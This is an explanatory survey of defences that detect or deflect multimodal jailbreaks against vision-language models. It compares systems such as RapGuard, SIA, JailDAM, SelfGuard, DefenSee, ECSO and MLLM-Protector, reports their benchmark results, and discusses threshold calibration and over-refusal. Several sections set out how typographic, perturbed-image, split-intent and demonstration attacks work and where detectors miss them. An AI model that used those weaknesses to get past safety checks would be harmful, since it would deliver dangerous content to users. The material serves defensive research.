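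With RapGuard, 97.1% of answers were harmless on MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated picture with text, compared with 85.9% with AdaShield and 51.4% with no defence. Jiang and colleagues also report that a rationale-based prompt worked better than a fixed prompt in the same procedure, so the second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

Jiang and colleagues left legal, financial, health and government topics out of the comparison, reasoning that even text-only models do badly on them. The omission matters because Wang and colleagues developed AdaShield-A for most of these topics, and these are also the topics where tailored advice should help most. One of RapGuard's own motivating examples is a question about medication.

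The self-check is mainly what preserves performance on harmless requests. When the researchers removed it and used the tailored prompt every time, LLaVA-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 33.2 to 29.0 and CogVLM's from 50.0 to 45.0. With the self-check, all the scores, including those for each ability, were identical to the undefended ones, as one would expect if the model approved every draft. This is a good result, but it applies only to everyday questions.

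The self-check also decides whether RapGuard adds a defence prompt. If the model wrongly approves a harmful draft, the user receives that draft. AdaShield-A's threshold has a similar weakness, but RapGuard bases its decision on the model's draft, so an attack in a new format does not automatically evade the check.

### SIA: stating the user's intention first

SIA, short for Safety via Intent Awareness, is aimed at attacks that split the harm between image and text. Na, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *SIA*, use three model calls for every request:

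1. The model describes the image in a caption.
2. It reads the caption and the user's question, along with five worked examples, and writes down the user's likely intention and its reasoning. Three of the examples involve harmful intentions and two are harmless.
3. It answers the question with the image, the caption and the inferred intention in front of it, under an instruction to give a safe and responsible answer.

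Unlike RapGuard, SIA has no check that lets a request skip the defence, so it always adds two calls.

Na and colleagues tested it on SIUO, a benchmark whose images and texts are each safe but can lead to unsafe answers in combination. The share of safe answers rose from 28% to 62% on Gemma-3-4B, from 31% to 56% on Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 19% to 52% on LLaVA-1.6-7B. However, LLaVA's score for effective answers fell from 92% to 78%, while the other two models' scores stayed level or improved.

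Adding only a caption to the normal input achieved between two-fifths and three-fifths of SIA's full improvement, raising safe answers to 49% for Gemma, 41% for Mistral and 37% for LLaVA. Removing the image from SIA's last step, while keeping the caption and the inferred intention, made Gemma and Mistral two or three points safer. This fits the view that safety training works better on text than on image vectors, but LLaVA did about five points worse without the image.

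Na and colleagues did not measure how often SIA refuses harmless requests, which is a concern because Long and colleagues had found that replacing the image with a caption and adding a safety prompt made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse most of them. SIA's worked examples could also lead the model to infer harmful intent too readily. In one of the three harmful examples, a user asks what is written on signs at a political rally. The example's answer attributes the question to political profiling or a wish to incite criticism, though a tourist or a journalist might ask the same thing.

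The choice of examples also affects safety. When the researchers drew the harmful examples at random from SIUO itself, Gemma gave safe answers about 70% of the time, compared with 62% with the standard set. Some of that increase may come from examples that closely resemble the test questions.

### Adding sample exchanges instead of instructions

Language models tend to continue patterns in their input. An attacker can exploit this by filling the prompt with demonstrations, which are sample exchanges where an assistant answers harmful questions. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tendency for defence by inserting demonstrations of safe behaviour.

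They treat the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, with each demonstration providing evidence for one or the other. In simplified form:

L = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + evidence from harmful demonstrations − evidence from harmless demonstrations

probability of harmful mode = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Here λ is the probability of the harmful mode before the model reads any demonstrations. If λ is 5%, the first term is about −2.9. Eight harmful demonstrations that each add 0.5 raise L to about 1.1 and the probability to 74%. Five harmless demonstrations that each subtract 0.5 then lower L to about −1.4 and the probability to 19%.

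Experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B roughly follow this pattern. With perturbed images, eight harmful demonstrations gave an ASR of 58%. When six of the eight were harmless, ASR was 27%, almost the same as with no demonstrations. The two-mode model is a simplification, but a formula of this kind predicted ASRs with an average error of about three percentage points in settings not used to fit it.

Harmless demonstrations have a cost if every request receives them. Inserting eight each time lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small detector, built on CLIP, that gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 520 harmful requests written by GPT-5 and 520 harmless questions about images. The system uses two thresholds, which it learns from the same data:

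- Below the lower threshold, the request goes to the target model unchanged.
- Between the thresholds, the system inserts five harmless demonstrations just before the request.
- Above the upper threshold, the system can refuse outright.

The defence needs no extra call to a language model. It runs the detector once per request, and the target model's input is longer when the system inserts demonstrations.

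On harmful requests with perturbed images, the defence lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR from 58% to 26%, while AdaShield lowered it to 36%. The model's average score on ordinary benchmarks fell by 0.6 points under the defence. With the same detector and thresholds, the ASR of Kimi-VL-A3B, another open model, fell from 51% to 24% and its benchmark average fell by 0.3 points.

The new defence's advantage over AdaShield was generally smaller on FigStep, the kind of attack AdaShield was designed for. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the new defence lowered the ASR from 15% to 7.5%, and AdaShield lowered it to 8.5%. On Kimi-VL-A3B, the new defence lowered it from 17.5% to 5.8%, and AdaShield lowered it to 9.8%.

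Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed. Of the harmful requests with perturbed images, 75% received demonstrations, 25% were refused and only 0.3% passed unchanged. ASR was 47% with refusals alone and 35% with demonstrations alone, so the demonstrations contributed more.

Still, about a third of the attacks that received demonstrations must have succeeded, since the other two routes account for almost none of the remaining 26% ASR. The defence also weakens when the attacker's demonstrations cover many topics, because it always uses the same harmless demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues considered matching these to the type of harm, as AdaShield-A does with its prompts, but decided this would make the detector too complex and resource-intensive to train. An attacker who also optimises the input to fool the detector can undo much of the protection.

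The middle band may be too wide. With a single threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones on a balanced test set. If it performed as well on the attacks above, refusing every input over that threshold would stop far more of them than inserting demonstrations did. But it would also refuse about one harmless request in 40, whereas a user whose harmless request receives demonstrations can still get an answer.

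## How do systems detect unsafe input and decline before answering?

Most detect-then-abstain pipelines follow the same pattern as the defence by Zhang and colleagues. A detector turns the image and the typed text into a risk score. Depending on the score, the target model answers as usual or with extra caution, or the system abstains. A system with a single threshold omits the cautious answer. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure. Guard models classify the content of a request directly, while other detectors measure side effects of an attack, such as unstable answers or unusual internal states.

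### Guard models that read image and text together

Llama Guard 4 is a guard model with 12 billion weights. According to Meta's listing, *llama guard 4 12b*, the company trained it on text and multiple images together, then fine-tuned it to classify content. It is a language model that generates text labelling a request safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, listing the categories of forbidden content involved. It can classify answers the same way.

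NVIDIA publishes results for Llama Guard 4 on an in-house test set. The model detected 41% of unsafe content when the prompt contained a single image and 61% when it contained several, with a false positive rate of 9% in both cases. On English text alone, it detected 69% with a false positive rate of 11%.

These figures come from classifying answers, and classifying requests is probably harder. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* page, which covers an earlier model, reports that the guard caught fewer unsafe requests than unsafe answers and raised more false alarms on requests. The page attributes this to ambiguity. The guard has to interpret the image to determine what a question such as "how do I buy this" refers to, whereas an answer usually names its subject.

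LlavaGuard's developers trained it on images that human experts had labelled with a safety rating, a category and a reason. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a jailbreak detector and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 7B version scored 0.76 and the 13B version 0.38, which is worse than guessing. Its developers designed LlavaGuard for moderating images and cleaning datasets, so its training may not suit this task.

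### Comparing altered copies of the input

JailGuard relies on the idea that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests. It makes several slightly altered copies of the input, has the target model answer each one and measures how much the answers differ. In simplified form, it flags the input if

average of d( f(altered copy), f(original) ) ≥ τ

where f is the target model's answer and d is a measure of the difference between two answers. A photograph of a loaf should produce much the same description after a small change. An attack that works only in one exact form may produce a harmful answer for one copy and a refusal for the next.

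JailGuard needs no training, but it requires several complete answers for every request. It can also miss attacks that still work after the input is altered. If large, legible writing stays readable after every alteration, the target model may give the same harmful answer each time, and the agreement looks like a sign of safety.

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses altered copies of an image to choose a typical answer rather than to detect unsafe input. It makes nine copies with random noise and collects ten answers, one for each copy and one for the original. It then turns the answers into vectors, sorts them into two clusters and returns the most typical answer from the larger cluster. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbed image, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 41% to 24%. A harmful answer still reaches the user whenever most of the copies produce one.

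CIDER uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can also remove noise, to make a cleaned copy of an image. It then measures how much the similarity between the image and the text changes after cleaning. If an attacker has optimised the pixels, cleaning should undo some of the effect and cause a large change. Structure-based attacks put writing in the image, which survives cleaning, so CIDER has little change to measure.

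In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested CIDER on three target models. Its AUROC against two perturbation-based attacks ranged from 0.13 to 0.84, so it was unreliable even on the kind of attack it is best suited to detect.

### Reading the target model's internal states

HiddenDetect checks a model's internal states for signs of refusal, which can appear even when the model goes on to comply. It builds a refusal vector from words typical of refusals. At selected layers, it converts the internal state into scores over the vocabulary and measures their cosine similarity to this vector. It treats inputs with high similarity as high-risk. HiddenDetect needs no training on jailbreaks, but the layers that best reflect safety are chosen by comparing safe and unsafe inputs. Operators need access to the model's internal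 states to use it.

Liang and colleagues' own method, Learning to Detect (LoD), replaces the fixed refusal vector with two trained parts. The first is a set of linear classifiers, one for each layer of the target model:

p = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here e is the internal state at that layer, w and b are learned, and p is the estimated probability that the request is unsafe. Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and openly unsafe requests, none of them jailbreaks. They found that the classifiers gave jailbreaks lower probabilities than openly unsafe requests, but clearly higher ones than harmless requests.

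The other part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Its input is the list of probabilities from each layer whose classifier is accurate enough. Liang and colleagues trained it only on harmless requests, so it rebuilds the probability patterns of those requests well and unfamiliar patterns badly. The rebuilding error is the risk score.

The table gives their results on five attacks, with harmless questions from SEED-Bench, a test of image understanding. Each cell shows the average AUROC, then the share of attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate.

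| Detector | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.45; 2% | 0.62; 4% | 0.42; 1% |
| JailGuard | 0.73; 11% | 0.53; 2% | 0.74; 21% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.87; 49% | 0.68; 9% | 0.94; 50% |
| LoD | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% |

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a usable threshold. HiddenDetect scored 0.94 on CogVLM but detected only half the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many at which the system would refuse too many harmless requests.

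The scores also depend on which harmless inputs the researchers choose. When Liang and colleagues used questions from MM-Vet v2 instead, JailGuard's AUROC on LLaVA fell from 0.73 to 0.48, possibly because answers to open-ended questions vary more between copies even when the input is harmless. LoD still did well, with AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.98.

LoD may have detected one of the attacks, MML, largely by recognising its format rather than its harmful content. MML disguises harmful content in a fixed format. On LLaVA, the risk scores for MML varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.085 to 0.238 for the other four attacks. Testing harmless requests in the same format would have settled this, but Liang and colleagues did not include any.

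### Distance from stored concepts and from normal inputs

Detectors can also work from the request alone, without running the target model. JailDAM starts with a memory of forbidden concepts. For each category in a content policy, GPT-4o writes 40 short concepts, such as "data breaches" for privacy. CLIP, which AdaShield-A also uses, turns the concepts into vectors. For each new request, JailDAM calculates how strongly the image and the text match every concept:

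z = softmax( E(input) · Pᵀ / √d )

E(input) is the CLIP vector of the image or the text, P is the table of concept vectors, and d is the length of each concept vector. The softmax function turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. An autoencoder trained on harmless requests then reconstructs these shares, and a large reconstruction error means high risk. JailDAM therefore requires a written policy and harmless examples, but no jailbreak examples for training.

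JailDAM also updates its memory while in use. When a request triggers an update, it subtracts the best-matching concepts from the request's vector and stores the remainder in place of its least-used concept. These updates raised AUROC on MM-SafetyBench from 0.90 to 0.95. No person checks the new entries, so a misleading input could also change the memory.

Nian and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.955, against 0.85 for the best competing system. However, they report two different figures for what appears to be the same system on JailBreakV-28K, 0.95 in the main results and 0.87 in the test of the memory updates.

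Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, also train without real jailbreaks, but they manufacture substitutes. They took 239 harmless image-text pairs from MM-Vet v2 and damaged them in three ways:

- They broke the link between image and text by swapping texts, replacing a key object in the question or blacking out half the image.
- They inserted a forbidden concept into the text and wrote a related phrase on the image.
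- They added a role-play instruction to the text and a harmless distracting phrase, such as "cute puppy", to the image.

SelfGuard learns a separate score for each of three kinds of damage and calculates risk as their weighted sum. A small classifier estimates whether the image and text belong together, an autoencoder like JailDAM's measures unusual matches with forbidden concepts, and a third component learns to distinguish manipulative formatting from ordinary rewording.

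SelfGuard's overall AUROC was 0.975 on the three benchmarks Nian and colleagues used. On MM-SafetyBench, its separate scores reached only 0.85 to 0.91, so combining them helped. On SIUO's split attacks, SelfGuard scored 0.85 and JailDAM 0.59. These attacks remain harder to detect, but checking whether the image and text fit together may give SelfGuard an advantage.

The harmless training and test examples both came from versions of MM-Vet, which could have made the task easier. Jing and colleagues therefore also trained SelfGuard on SEED-Bench and tested it with MM-Vet questions. Its AUROC on JailBreakV-28K was 0.94, compared with 0.98 when both sets came from MM-Vet.

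A detector can score well on FigStep by treating every image of text as an attack, because MM-Vet's harmless images mostly show something other than text. Jing and colleagues also tested for this by turning XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless into FigStep-style images. When these replaced MM-Vet as the harmless inputs, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.54 for JailDAM and from 0.81 to 0.17 for HiddenDetect on a 7B model, while SelfGuard stayed at 0.998.

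This is good evidence that JailDAM and HiddenDetect respond to how the image looks, to alarming words or to both. It is weaker evidence that SelfGuard recognises harm, because SelfGuard may have told the two groups apart partly by the typed text. The harmless images all came with a typed instruction to answer the question in the image, while the FigStep images came with FigStep's own stock sentence.

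### DefenSee, step by step

A multi-stage system can gather evidence from several tools before it decides whether to answer. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) converts an image, such as the hardware shop customer's photo of a drain cleaner label, into text and then asks the target model to judge the whole request.

1. CLIP compares the request with small sets of known harmful and known harmless examples. If the request looks safe enough, it goes straight to the target model.
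2. Otherwise, three tools process the photograph in parallel. One produces a heatmap of the regions that most affect an image model, another cuts out the main object, and the third reads any writing. They might produce a highlighted hazard symbol, a bottle without its background and the word "corrosive".
3. GPT-4o describes the processed images in words. It treats the most and least active regions of the heatmap separately, since an attacker might hide something in an area that a model tends to ignore.
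4. The system puts the descriptions, the writing and the customer's question into a final prompt, which casts the target model as a security auditor. If the request could lead to harmful content, the model must give a set refusal. Otherwise it must answer safely and correctly.

In DefenSee's last step, which Wang, Fok and Thing call a cross-modal consistency check, the target model uses all the evidence to make the decision. DefenSee does not calculate a consistency score. Like AdaShield-S, the prompt pairs a set refusal with an instruction to answer harmless requests.

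On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee lowered the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 47% to 1.4%. It also refused between 12% and 14% of MM-Vet's harmless questions on the two models tested, even though its first step, a comparison with known examples, should let most ordinary requests through.

The three image tools seem to contribute little individually. On images that combine a generated picture with writing, ASR was 1.8% with all three tools and 1.9% without the text reader, a difference of two attacks in 1,680, even though these images contain the harmful phrase in legible writing. GPT-4o probably reads the writing anyway when it describes the image. Wang, Fok and Thing did not test the final prompt with a plain GPT-4o description of the original image, so a much simpler system might do almost as well. Part of the protection may also come from GPT-4o being far stronger than the models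 it was helping to defend.

### How many refusals are correct?

A second check can remove many of the false alarms that arise because attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 2%:

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

share of refusals that are correct = 95 / (95 + 198) = 32%

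About two in three refusals would go to users with harmless requests. The system could run a second, more careful check on the 293 flagged requests alone. If this check keeps 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 20 false alarms remain:

share of refusals that are correct = 90 / (90 + 20) = 82%

In exchange, the system now catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 95.

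This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. The second check may wrongly flag 10% of harmless requests in general, but the only harmless requests it receives here are the 198 that the first wrongly flagged. Those requests probably resemble attacks, and the features that triggered the first check may also trigger the second.

Jing and colleagues' results suggest that detectors often flag harmless questions because they contain words associated with danger. They rewrote MM-Vet questions to include such words while keeping the questions harmless. JailDAM wrongly flagged 82% of them, HiddenDetect flagged 45% on a 7B model and 54% on a 13B model, and SelfGuard flagged 18%. By contrast, HiddenDetect on the 7B model flagged 5% of harmless questions that loosely matched their images. JailDAM compares CLIP vectors and HiddenDetect uses the model's internal states, so detectors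 that rely on very different signals can make the same mistake.

If all 198 false alarms involved such wording and the second check kept 45% of them, about 89 would remain, and only about half of the refusals would be correct. The true share could be lower, because Jing and colleagues did not report how often two detectors flagged the same question.

If both checks tend to recognise the same attacks, the second will discard fewer true alarms, which is one benefit of shared errors. Operators can't work out the combined effect from the separate error rates, so they have to measure it by running the full pipeline on realistic requests.

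### Setting the threshold

Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard at five thresholds and reported the share of harmful inputs it detected and the share of its alarms that were correct. The false positive rates in the table follow from those figures, assuming the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. The last column applies the same rates to traffic in which 1% of requests are harmful.

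| Threshold | Harmful inputs detected | False positive rate | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 34% | 75% | 3% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 17% | 85% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 14% | 88% | 7% |
| 0.45 | 92% | 5.5% | 94% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 0.9% | 99% | 43% |

Jing and colleagues found the best balance at a threshold of 0.45, where 94% of alarms in the test were correct. If only 1% of traffic were harmful, six in seven alarms at that threshold would be false. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would cut false alarms by about five-sixths, but the detector would miss almost a third of the attacks.

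One way to choose a threshold is to score harmless requests and decide how many to flag. Liang and colleagues used about 200 questions from MOAT, another image benchmark, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile, so that 10% of the questions exceeded it. On LLaVA, the threshold was 0.075.

That threshold suited SEED-Bench, whose questions had an average risk score of 0.010. But MM-Vet v2's harmless questions averaged 0.107, above the threshold, so the detector would probably flag a large share of them. Operators should therefore calibrate the threshold on requests from their own service. The hardware shop, for instance, would need to include many photographs of solvents, blades and warning labels.

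Another way is to assign a cost to each kind of error. Wang, Fok and Thing chose DefenSee's thresholds by minimising

ASR + false refusal rate

on samples from MM-SafetyBench and MM-Vet, the same benchmarks they used to evaluate it. That overlap probably flatters the results. Equal weights also conceal a strong assumption about costs. In a service where 1% of requests are harmful, the expected cost per request is

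0.01 × cost of a harmful answer × ASR + 0.99 × cost of a wrong refusal × false refusal rate

The two rates have equal weight only if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That ratio may be reasonable when the harmful answer gives dangerous instructions, but hardly when it gives unwanted financial advice.

DefenSee's paper gives two conflicting rules for combining its thresholds. In the main text, the defence switches on if a request is similar enough to a known harmful example or different enough from every known harmless one. In the appendix, it switches on only if both are true. The main text's rule would catch more attacks but also interfere with more harmless requests, so anyone rebuilding DefenSee would need to know which rule produced the results.

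Small calibration sets limit how precisely an operator can set a threshold. SelfGuard's calibration set had 60 harmless examples and 60 harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench. Each harmless example changes the measured false positive rate by 1.7 percentage points, so the set can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%. SelfGuard also trains without real harmful examples but uses them to choose its threshold.

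### Refusing, warning or answering in part

When a system sends a fixed refusal, the outcome depends entirely on the detector. The defence versions of JailDAM and SelfGuard instead prompt the target model. JailDAM's prompt warns the model and tells it to refuse. SelfGuard uses two thresholds to choose its prompt. For a doubtful request, the prompt tells the model to check for harm and then refuse or answer, and for a clearly unsafe one, it tells the model to reply "I am sorry".

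With these systems, a correct alarm leads to a refusal only if the target model follows the instruction. JailDAM's detector doesn't depend on the target model, yet with its defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98% of JailBreakV-28K attacks and CogVLM refused 75%. Most of that gap probably comes from how the models responded to the added prompt. An operator could close the gap by sending the refusal directly.

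When a detector wrongly flags a safe request, such as the drain cleaner customer's, a cautious model may still answer if the prompt leaves the decision to it, whereas a fixed refusal never allows an answer. The assistant can also redirect its answer. For example, if a customer photographs two cleaning products and asks how to combine them, it can explain that mixing them may be dangerous and suggest using one alone. SHIELD has a similar option to reframe a request.

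A system can also remove the suspicious part of the input and answer the rest. *GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into patches and uses CLIP to compare each patch with descriptions of unsafe content. It blacks out the patches that match too closely, then adds a short safety statement and increases the target model's attention to it. On SPA-VL, a set of harmful image questions, GuardAlign lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 46% to 10%. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions rose slightly, from 78.5% to 79.2%.

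Masking avoids a blanket refusal, but it can change the question without the user knowing. If GuardAlign blacked out the hazard symbol on the drain cleaner, the model might leave out the need for gloves in its advice. When the missing detail matters, an open refusal may be safer than a confident answer based on a partly masked label.

### Learning from detected attacks

A detector normally treats the hundredth copy of an attack just like the first. Test-Time Immunization (TIM) uses the attacks it detects to train the target model to refuse similar ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, describe a loop that runs while the model is in use:

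1. The target model generates an answer, and the system adds a learned token to the end. Training has adjusted this token to gather information about whether the answer is harmful.
2. A small classifier reads the token's internal state at a middle layer and decides whether the model has been jailbroken.
3. If so, the system stores the request together with a refusal. It also stores the detected case as a new example for the detector.
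4. The system trains a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, to produce the refusal. It mixes in ordinary questions and answers to limit over-refusal.

TIM changes how the model responds, so it falls outside the strict definition of an inference-time defence, and an operator with only API access can't use it. It also checks the finished answer instead of the request, so an attack has to work at least once before TIM can learn from it.

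On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the attack success rate for FigStep fell from 100% to 1.4% over the whole test, and for MM-SafetyBench it fell from 99.8% to 1.0%. No attacks succeeded in the second half of either test. The model refused none of the ordinary requests in the FigStep test and 2.3% in the MM-SafetyBench test. Yu and colleagues counted refusals by matching opening phrases, which suits a model that has just learned to produce such phrases.

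The detector does not have to be very sensitive if attacks repeat. In a test on Llama-3-8B with a text-only attack, TIM recognised 40% of the successful jailbreaks, but the attack success rate still fell from 94% to 1%. A few examples were enough to teach the model to refuse that attack.

False alarms do more harm here than in an ordinary pipeline because each one becomes a training example that teaches the model to refuse a harmless request. To keep the detector stable, Yu and colleagues train only layers after the one it reads. In a version that had neither this separation nor the learned token, over-refusal on MM-SafetyBench rose from 2.3% to 10.7%. They attribute the increase to training that disturbed the detector, which then mislabelled more harmless requests as attacks for the model to train on.

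The tests contained hundreds of attacks of one or two kinds, so TIM had many chances to benefit from what it had learned. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer could still succeed on the first attempt, unless the operator withholds each answer until the detector has checked it.

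## What changes when the system checks a draft answer instead?

An input detector has to predict whether a request will lead to a harmful answer, while a system that waits for the target model's draft can check the answer itself. This helps most when an attacker has split the harm between image and text. In the surprise party example, the photograph and the request for a message to Anna are each harmless, but a draft message that mentions the guests behind the sofa gives the surprise away in plain text.

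Checking the draft can also prevent needless refusals. An input detector may flag a parent's question about spilled bleach, but an answer about opening windows and rinsing the floor should pass a check of the draft. The system also doesn't need to intervene when an attack fails because the target model refuses or misreads the image.

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful. Five models sorted the cases into safe and unsafe, using different information each time. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

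| Model | Image and question | Caption and question | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.6 | 82.6 | 95.0 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 90.2 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 84.8 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 61.3 | 66.0 | 86.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 84.3 | 83.0 | 88.5 |

Every model did best when it was shown the draft answer. The test was fairly easy, though, because all the harmless answers came from ordinary questions in LLaVA's training data. It therefore provides little evidence of how the models handle harmless answers on dangerous-sounding subjects.

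Checking a finished draft makes users wait longer to see an answer. Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, but a system that checks drafts has to hold the answer back until the check is complete. If a model writes 30 tokens a second, a 300-token draft takes 10 seconds, and the check adds to that. The system also uses computing power on drafts it then discards.

### ECSO: answering again without the image

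Gou and colleagues' defence, ECSO, uses the target model for every step and needs no training.

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The same model receives the image, the request and its draft, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the draft is harmful. If the verdict is no, the user receives the draft.
3. If the verdict is yes, the model writes a caption for the image. The captioning instruction includes the user's question, so that the caption covers the details the question depends on.
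4. The model answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

RapGuard also has the model draft an answer and judge it, but keeps the image for the second attempt. ECSO drops the image because safety training works better on text. Gou and colleagues tested this on VLSafe, which pairs openly harmful typed requests with harmless pictures. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the picture, but nearly always without it. Chen and colleagues later found that adding an unrelated image didn't make most of the models they tested less safe, so dropping the image may help newer models less.

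On eight MM-SafetyBench topics, using images that combine a picture with text, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 49% to 86%. (The paper's table lists an undefended average of 32%, but its rows average 49%, which also fits the stated gain of 37.6 points.) Part of the gain comes from dropping the image. When Gou and colleagues kept the image alongside the caption, the share of harmless answers fell from 92% to 86% on VLSafe and by more on MM-SafetyBench.

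ECSO made almost no difference on the other five topics, which include legal, financial and health advice. LLaVA's share of acceptable answers rose from 2.2% to 2.5%. Even with typed requests and no image, the share was only 10.5%. ECSO depends on the language model already refusing text requests, which it rarely did on these topics.

### What the caption leaves out

A caption can omit or misstate what the image shows. One of the paper's examples is a question about two elephants. A general caption left out their positions and led to a wrong answer, while a caption written for the question included them.

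ECSO lowers average accuracy on harmless questions only slightly because it rarely reaches the captioning step. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding, ShareGPT4V-7B wrongly flagged 4.2% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 66.1% with a question-specific caption and to 65.8% with a general one. ECSO leaves unflagged answers alone, so the whole loss must come from the flagged questions, where accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points with the question-specific caption and 17 with the general one.

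Suppose ECSO wrongly flags the answer to the hardware shop's customer, who asked how long to leave drain cleaner in a pipe. The caption should include the time printed on the label. If the caption gives the wrong time, the model can't correct it in the last step because it can no longer see the label.

The image can still affect the final answer through the caption. In one example, the model captioned a picture of a numbered list with three empty items by filling them in. In another, a perturbed image made the model write a hateful caption. The model still refused in the last step, but a single example is weak evidence that it would do so reliably.

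### MLLM-Protector: a detector and a rewriter

*MLLM-Protector* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses separate models to judge and correct the draft. The harm detector is a language model with 3 billion weights, with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single harmfulness score. It reads only the answer. If it flags the answer, a second model with 7 billion weights, called the detoxifier, uses the typed question and the harmful draft to write a replacement. The replacement also takes the draft's place in the conversation history, so later answers don't build on the harmful text.

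Pi and colleagues chose rewriting because a stock refusal can fit badly with the conversation and frustrate users. They trained the detoxifier on questions that each had an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. The detoxifier never receives the image, so it can't check its rewritten answer against the image.

On six MM-SafetyBench topics, again with combined images, MLLM-Protector lowered LLaVA-7B's ASR from 61% to 13%. On FigStep, it lowered the rate from 79% to 6%. The exception was pornography, where the rate fell only from 53% to 42%.

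Wang and colleagues reported a much worse result for the same category in the paper that introduced AdaShield, a rival defence. They found that the harm detector was only 4.34% accurate on the pornography questions in QR when LLaVA was the target model. Across QR, LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR was 76% without MLLM-Protector and 78% with it.

Keyword scoring can count a harmless rewrite as a successful attack. But when Wang and colleagues had a GPT model recheck the answers, MLLM-Protector still lowered the attack success rate only from 68% to 65% on QR and from 87% to 77% on FigStep. Wang and colleagues developed a competing method, so they have an interest in this result, and they used more topics than Pi and colleagues did. Still, both papers point to pornography as a weak spot.

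The detector's scores on its developers' own data may also be misleadingly high. It recognised 99.9% of harmful answers in a validation set drawn from the same sources as its training data. In SafeRLHF, a collection of text answers with safety labels, it recognised only 82%, even though it had been trained on part of that collection.

It also wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless answers in the validation set with images. Even so, Pi and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B's MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 30.9, though its accuracy on GQA, another test of questions about images, fell from 62.0% to 60.8%. The detoxifier may have kept most of the wrongly flagged answers close to the originals, whereas a fixed refusal would have replaced them entirely.

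### Ready-made answer classifiers

An operator can also run a general-purpose classifier, such as Llama Guard, on the draft. *ShieldLM* (2024) criticises Llama Guard for being hard to customise and for explaining its labels poorly. ShieldLM is an answer classifier designed to follow an operator's own rules and give reasons for its verdicts.

A classifier's built-in policy can differ from the operator's. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 as a judge of attacks on multimodal models. Attack success rates were lower with Llama Guard 3 than with the paper's keyword scoring, partly because the classifier did not label some of the sensitive topics in the tests as harmful. A pipeline that relied on it would let answers on those topics through.

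A classifier that reads only the answer also lacks context. "Yes, wait twenty minutes and then rinse" may be good advice for one product and dangerous for another. Showing the classifier the request and the image provides that context but also brings back the task of working out what they mean together.

### SafeProbing: checking while the model writes

A system can shorten the wait by checking the answer while the model is still writing it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation as the Safety Reminder, that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after harmful content. Its defence, SafeProbing, tests how likely the model would be to add such a warning at a given point in the answer.

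At randomly chosen steps, SafeProbing provisionally adds the words "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer. It then calculates how improbable the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical":

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | request, answer so far, "Note that this is", earlier tokens of the continuation)

Here n is the number of tokens in the continuation. L should be high after a bread recipe, where the warning would be out of place, and low after harmful instructions. If L falls below 2.0, which corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

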